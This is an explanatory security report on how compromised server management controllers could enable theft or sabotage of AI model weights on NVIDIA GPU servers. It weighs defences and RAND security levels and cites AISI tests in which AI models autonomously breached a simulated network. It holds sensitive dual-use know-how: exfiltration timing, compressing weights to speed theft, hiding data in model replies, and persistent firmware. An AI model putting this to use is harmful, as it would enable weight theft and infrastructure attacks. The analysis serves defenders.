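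There is no public record of anyone stealing model weights through any server's BMC. To steal them, an intruder on the BMC would probably have to take over the host first, as NVIDIA's researchers did on NVIDIA hardware. Stopping a training run is much easier, because the BMC's ordinary power controls are enough.

### Where a training server keeps the weights

The GPUs hold the working copy of the weights in their own memory. Parts of the model also pass through the host's memory when the host loads or saves it. The training program usually saves its checkpoints to shared network storage, sometimes writing them to the server's own disks first.

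| Location | Directly from the BMC | After taking over the host |
|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | No public demonstration | Inferred, since the host normally has full access |
| Host memory | Researchers did this on HPE and Dell servers, but not on a DGX | Inferred, for the same reason |
| Local disks | No public demonstration | NVIDIA's team did this on NVIDIA hardware with an unencrypted disk |
| Networked checkpoint storage | Unlikely, unless the management network connects to it | Inferred, if the host can log in to the storage |

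In an ordinary set-up, the hypervisor, which runs virtual machines on the host, can read all of the system's memory and all of the GPU's, according to *Hopper Confidential Computing*, a talk by engineers from NVIDIA and Microsoft (Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, 2023). An intruder who controls the host can therefore read model weights in GPU memory without exploiting a flaw in the GPU.

The BMC has a much narrower connection. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) write in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, an NVIDIA white paper, that it uses a simple hardware link called SMBus for jobs such as GPU inventory, temperature readings and firmware updates. They write that the GPUs "lock out access to any paths that can access tenant data", apparently when a protection called confidential computing is on. This suggests that such paths may exist when it is off, but the paper doesn't describe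 any.

SMBus would be a poor way to copy a large model even if it did reach the weights. Its fastest standard speed is about one megabit per second. If eight GPUs divided a 1 TB model equally, each would hold 125 GB, and reading one GPU's share would take:

125 × 10⁹ bytes × 8 / 10⁶ bits per second = 1,000,000 seconds, or 11.6 days

Transferring all eight shares over one link would take about three months. The HMC may have faster connections to the GPUs, but NVIDIA has not said publicly whether an HMC administrator could read their memory.

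Host memory is a more realistic direct target. Moore describes research from 2019 in which HPE's iLO 4 and Dell's iDRAC controllers could reach the host's memory without a host login or any software on the host. Researchers recovered encryption keys from an HPE server that the NotPetya malware had locked. The host's operating system could not detect the access.

An intruder who could read host memory through a compromised controller would probably get more from a disk encryption key or a storage password than from trying to copy the weights, because keys and passwords are tiny compared with a model. The HPE controller reached host memory through a 16 MB window, and a 1 TB model is 62,500 times that size.

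Nobody has published the same attack on a DGX. Moore found it harder on Supermicro servers with ASPEED chips, a common type of BMC processor, because it takes extra steps and a restart of the host. The host can also block the attack with an IOMMU, hardware that limits which memory each device can reach, but some hypervisors configure it in a way that leaves their virtual machines' memory open to the BMC.

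The evidence from NVIDIA's own hardware concerns the local disk. The team that used the BMC to get a command prompt on the host found old firmware images on that disk, which was unencrypted. They did not find weights, but a checkpoint stored there would have been just as readable.

Networked storage probably matters most, because it holds complete checkpoints in one place. A BMC on a properly separate network can't reach that storage, but the host usually can, and usually has whatever credentials the training program uses. An attacker who takes over one host could therefore get far more of the model than the part on that server.

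### Copying a terabyte

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 TB. Management ports often run at 1 gigabit per second. At that rate:

10¹² bytes × 8 = 8 × 10¹² bits

8 × 10¹² bits / 10⁹ bits per second = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours

At two bytes per parameter, the time doubles to 4.4 hours. Both figures assume that the port runs at full speed throughout. A real theft would probably take longer, because the BMC has a small processor and the data must first travel from the host to the BMC over an internal link that may be slower than the port.

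| Sustained rate | Time to copy 1 TB |
|---|---|
| 10 Mb/s | 9.3 days |
| 100 Mb/s | 22 hours |
| 1 Gb/s | 2.2 hours |
| 10 Gb/s | 13 minutes |
| 400 Gb/s | 20 seconds |

The last row is the top speed of one ConnectX-7 network adapter, the type used in a DGX H100. Those adapters mostly connect servers to one another and to storage, so a thief would still have to get the data out of the building through a slower connection. The host's network is still a more likely route than the management port, because it has more capacity and regularly carries checkpoints of this size. A management network mostly carries sensor readings and short commands, so a terabyte of traffic would stand out there if someone was monitoring it.

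Dividing a model between servers, known as sharding, makes theft harder. A common training method needs about 16 bytes of GPU memory per parameter, because the GPUs also store gradients and other working values. A DGX H100 has 640 GB of GPU memory, so a trillion parameters would need:

10¹² × 16 bytes = 16 TB

16 TB / 0.64 TB = 25 servers

An intruder on one of these hosts might find only 4% of the weights in its GPUs, and combining them with weights from other hosts would require knowing how the training program had divided the model. Sharding gives less protection if all 25 BMCs share a flaw or a password, and almost none if the host can read complete checkpoints. It also gives less protection once the model is in use, because a single DGX B200 has 1.44 TB of GPU memory and could hold the whole 1 TB model while answering users' requests.

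An attacker could shorten the transfer by compressing the weights first. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) reduced a small language model, Qwen2-1.5B, to 1.15 bits per parameter. After they retrained it on a billion tokens, about 0.01% of the original training data, its accuracy on a standard knowledge test was 1.6% lower. At 1.15 bits per parameter, the trillion-parameter model would shrink to 144 GB and take about 19 minutes to send at 1 Gb/s.

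It is uncertain whether this compression would do as little damage to a frontier model. Brown and colleagues found signs that larger models compress better, but mainly by measuring how closely the compressed weights match the originals. They did not test whether a very large model kept its more advanced abilities. The thief would also need to compress the weights on the victim's host or GPUs before sending them, because the job is heavy and a BMC is far too weak for it.

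The same paper models a much slower theft, in which an attacker hides the weights in a server's normal replies to users. With c as the factor by which compression shrinks the model, the time in days is:

T = M / (c × E × N × s)

M is the model's size in bits, E is the amount of data each user receives per day, N is the number of accounts the attacker controls, and s is the fraction of each reply that can carry hidden data. If the defender has a fixed chance p of noticing the theft each day, an attacker who needs T days finishes undetected with probability (1 − p)ᵀ. For p = 5%, that is 0.6% over 100 days but 60% over 10 days. Compressing the model therefore shortens the theft and gives the defender fewer chances to notice it.

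One defence in this line of research is an upload limit, which caps how much data a server can send, based on what its customers need. A BMC has its own network port, so limiting only the host's traffic leaves a second way out. The management network therefore needs a limit too. This should cause little disruption, since a BMC rarely has a good reason to send large amounts of data. Brown and colleagues instead favour a hidden watermark in the weights, but this only helps to identify a model after it has been stolen.

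### Firmware that survives reinstallation

Reinstalling the host's operating system, or even replacing its disks, does not change the BMC's firmware, settings or accounts, because they are stored on a separate flash chip.

Attackers have already exploited this on HPE servers. Moore cites iLOBleed, malicious firmware that researchers found in HPE iLO 4 controllers in 2021 and that had been there since about 2020. It could wipe the host's disks on command. When an administrator tried to upgrade the controller, iLOBleed simulated the upgrade and stayed in place. An owner who checks a BMC's version number through the BMC itself is therefore relying on a component that may be compromised.

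Signed firmware does not prevent every lasting change to a controller. Moore found that an intruder could make such a change on one unnamed vendor's controllers by restoring an altered settings file, which was unsigned. The firmware stayed the same, and a factory reset did not remove the change. He confirmed this across about four generations of hardware but does not link it to NVIDIA.

Eclypsium demonstrated in 2019 that malicious firmware is a particular problem for companies that rent out whole servers, because it can persist from one customer to the next. On a GPU server, the next customer might be an AI developer who loads valuable weights.

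Data left in the GPUs is easier to deal with. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud explain that resetting a Hopper GPU erases its memory and session keys, whether or not confidential computing is on. The reset does not affect the BMC, so a provider has to check or replace the BMC's firmware separately between customers, preferably with a method that does not rely on the old firmware.

### Sabotage and shutdown

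An intruder who wants to disrupt training can simply switch servers off. If a job on 1,024 GPUs saves a checkpoint every hour, an unexpected stop loses half an hour of work on average:

1,024 GPUs × 0.5 hours = 512 GPU-hours

Restarting the job adds to this, and switching off a single server can be enough to force a restart. Operators might at first mistake repeated shutdowns for hardware faults, which are common in large clusters. The BMC's logs could help them tell the difference, unless the intruder had altered the logs.

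An intruder with access to every BMC, or to the software that manages them, could shut down a whole cluster at once. The owner could restart the servers fairly quickly if the intruder had only cut their power. Damaged firmware would take much longer to repair, because technicians might have to work on each machine in person.

A BMC may also be able to slow a server down. Moore lists commands for some AMD processors that can change power limits, temperature controls and memory speed. Firmware from six vendors marks these commands as available to an ordinary user account. Moore does not name NVIDIA among the six, and he cautions that this marking does not prove what a device will accept.

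Changing the model itself would be harder, because an intruder would have to take over the host and then alter the training data, the program or the weights without causing an obvious failure. No one has publicly demonstrated this from a BMC. A developer could detect later tampering with checkpoint files by comparing them with hashes (short digital fingerprints) recorded when the files were saved. The hashes would not reveal changes an intruder made during training.

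### Secure Boot, disk encryption and the root of trust

The usual defences protect against different parts of an attack, and none of them stops a BMC administrator from switching the server off.

| Defence | Against theft through the host | Against malicious BMC firmware |
|---|---|---|
| Secure Boot with a firmware password | Blocks one of the two routes NVIDIA's team used | No protection |
| Disk encryption | Protects the disk while it is locked | No protection |
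| NVIDIA's root of trust | Little protection if the intruder has a valid login | Should block altered firmware where it covers the BMC |
| Remote attestation | Can withhold the model's key from an altered system | Does not measure the BMC |
| GPU confidential computing | Strong protection inside the virtual machine and GPUs | No protection, but limits what the firmware can reach |

A firmware password stops an intruder from turning off Secure Boot in the settings menu, but it probably doesn't stop them from disabling it through the flash chip, as NVIDIA's team did.

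On the DGX H100 and H200, the option that protects the settings stored on that chip restricts the operating system, and NVIDIA describes no such limit on the BMC. Since version 23.09.20, administrators have been able to clear the stored settings through Redfish. The release notes don't specify whether this also removes the firmware password or changes Secure Boot, so owners would need to test this before relying on either. Moore also found management commands in other makers' firmware that can access BIOS passwords or boot order, so the weakness is not unique to NVIDIA.

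Disk encryption protects less once the server has unlocked the disk. Many servers keep the key in a TPM, a security chip that can release it automatically at start-up. If the owner has tied the key to the Secure Boot settings, the TPM should not release it after an intruder changes them. Once the server is running, however, anyone who controls the operating system can read the disk. The key is also in host memory, where researchers have found such keys by using an HPE BMC.

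If NVIDIA's external root of trust covers the BMC, it should reject altered BMC firmware at the next start. It cannot detect an attacker using a valid administrator account, and it does not correct flaws in firmware that NVIDIA has signed. A check on the firmware alone would also miss Moore's settings-file attack.

NVIDIA also turned on "EROT background copy" in version 23.09.20 of the H100's BMC firmware. This probably updates the backup copy of the firmware to match the active one. If so, it would prevent an old, vulnerable version from remaining as the backup after an update, as can happen on the DGX A100.

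### Whether NVIDIA trusts the BMC

NVIDIA treats the BMC as a possible route for an attacker when confidential computing is on. This technology uses processor and GPU features to protect a workload even from the people who run the server. Without it, the BMC is in practice a trusted part of the machine, because a BMC administrator can take over the host and the host can read everything.

Nertney and Mandakolathur write that technicians who log in to a BMC get "full system access to everything in the node", and that the effects could be "catastrophic" if that access fell into the wrong hands. They say that in confidential mode the BMC can obtain only anonymous information about the GPU's health.

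*NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), an independent study of the H100 by researchers at IBM and Ohio State University, describes the same boundary in more detail. In its account of NVIDIA's threat model, an attacker can use the BMC to change GPU settings, install other GPU firmware, and move a GPU from one virtual machine to another. Confidential computing is meant to keep data secret despite all this.

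It works in five steps:

1. The workload runs in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts so that the host cannot read it.
2. The GPU starts in confidential mode, erases its memory and blocks outside access to most of it.
3. The GPU and its driver inside the virtual machine agree on secret keys, which they use to encrypt the data that passes between them.
4. The GPU produces a signed report on its firmware and settings, and a verification service compares the report with known good values. This check is called remote attestation.
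5. If the check succeeds, a separate key service releases the key that decrypts the model.

The fifth step is part of a design that NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes for companies that run a model on someone else's servers. The weights reach the server encrypted, and the host never receives the key.

A BMC can still switch confidential mode off, as Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud point out. The change takes effect only after the GPU resets, which erases its memory, and the GPU's next report records the new mode. An intruder who tried this would lose the weights already in the GPU and, if the key service checks the report, would not get the key to load them again. The route NVIDIA's researchers took from the BMC to the host should not expose the weights either, because the host is also outside the boundary.

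This is the only defence considered here that is designed for an attacker who already controls both the BMC and the host, but it has several limits.

The GPU does not encrypt its memory. According to Gu and colleagues, it relies on access controls, because NVIDIA considers it impractical for an attacker to open the chip package and read the memory directly. A flaw in those controls would therefore expose unencrypted weights. Gu and colleagues reported their security findings to NVIDIA. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a 2026 study of the same technology, tested whether data stays protected while moving between the processor and the GPU, and its security findings were also reported to NVIDIA.

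An eight-GPU Hopper server in confidential mode sends data between its GPUs unencrypted. The HMC manages the switches that carry this traffic, so a compromised HMC is a bigger concern on Hopper than on Blackwell, which encrypts the traffic. Nobody has shown that an HMC administrator could read it. NVIDIA requires Hopper board firmware 1.8.0 or later for this mode, and the known Hopper HMC flaw affects only earlier versions.

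NVIDIA also limits each confidential virtual machine to eight GPUs, according to the August 2025 white paper, while a large training run may use thousands. The zero-trust design leaves the protection of network connections and storage to the application, so a developer has to encrypt checkpoints and traffic between servers separately. The newer Vera Rubin NVL72 extends confidential computing to a whole rack, according to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, but this does not help owners of older DGX and HGX machines.

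The attestation measurements that Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud list cover the GPU's hardware settings, firmware and driver code, but not the BMC's firmware. A successful check therefore shows that the GPU is in a state in which a compromised BMC should not be able to read its data, but it doesn't show whether the BMC is compromised. NVIDIA says the check typically happens once, at start-up. A user can request a new report at any time, and a developer with very valuable weights has reason to do so regularly.

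Finally, NVIDIA says that confidential computing does not protect against denial of service, so a BMC intruder could still cut the power to a fully protected server.

### How large the risk is

There are good reasons to think the risk to weights is small. Most of Moore's 123 findings require a valid login, and he found only four ways to attack without one, on three vendors' systems. An intruder on a well-isolated management network would still have to take over a host, find a complete copy of the model and send it out unnoticed.

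Thieves also have many other options. The RAND report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. They include bribing or threatening employees and breaking into a supplier that already has access. RAND counted one, arguably two, known leaks of leading models, citing Meta's in 2023 and Mistral's in 2024. Both models leaked after their developers had shared copies with outsiders, so neither case involved a BMC.

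The lack of known thefts is weaker evidence than it seems. BMCs often fall outside normal security monitoring, and NVIDIA warns that an intruder's continued presence on one can be "difficult or even impossible to detect". The iLOBleed malware stayed hidden for about a year, even though it was destructive and ran on widely used servers. A thief quietly copying one model could be more careful. Attackers had also been using BMCs for years before CISA listed the AMI login flaw as exploited in 2025. Moore cites the JungleSec ransomware of 2018.

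Some attackers can get a login or find a new flaw much more easily than others. RAND's five security levels, based partly on interviews with 32 experts, describe which attackers a developer should be able to stop. The examples of BMC weaknesses in the last column below are inferences and not part of RAND's definitions.

| Level | Attackers the developer should be able to stop | BMC weakness they might use |
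|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A factory password on a BMC open to the internet |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | A known flaw that the owner has not fixed |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | A stolen password, or an employee's access to the management network |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | A flaw that the firmware's maker does not know about |
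| SL5 | The top priorities of the most capable states | Several unknown flaws, or firmware altered before delivery |

In June 2024, SecurityWeek reported RAND's view that protecting internet-connected models from the most capable attackers was "currently not feasible", and that the necessary measures could take five years. In *Security*, a later talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most frontier labs were between security levels 2 and 3, with a few perhaps starting on level 4. This was a personal estimate, since labs do not publish their levels. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led the RAND study, argues that market forces alone won't solve the problem.

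If that estimate is about right, many labs could not reliably stop a state that chose to attack through a BMC. A state might instead use bribery or exploit a flaw in ordinary software, since either might be easier. But if a developer secured those routes and neglected its BMCs, attackers would have more reason to target the BMCs.

AI is also making the first stage of such an attack easier. On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models compromised the network without human help in every completed run, although AISI had not planted a way in. A model had first completed an attack on AISI's small, weakly defended network only that April.

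Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the costs:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had reviewed the design. Besides running existing tools, the models tested hypotheses and built or repaired tools of their own, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations.

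The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The published results don't mention BMCs or GPU servers, so they are evidence about getting into a company's network, not about compromising those systems afterward.

Moore's study gives some evidence about the next stage, although an expert guided the AI models that searched BMC firmware in that study. Nobody has publicly shown an AI model getting from a company's network through a BMC to a model's weights. But it is no longer safe to assume that only a state has the resources to find both a way into the management network and a new flaw in its controllers.
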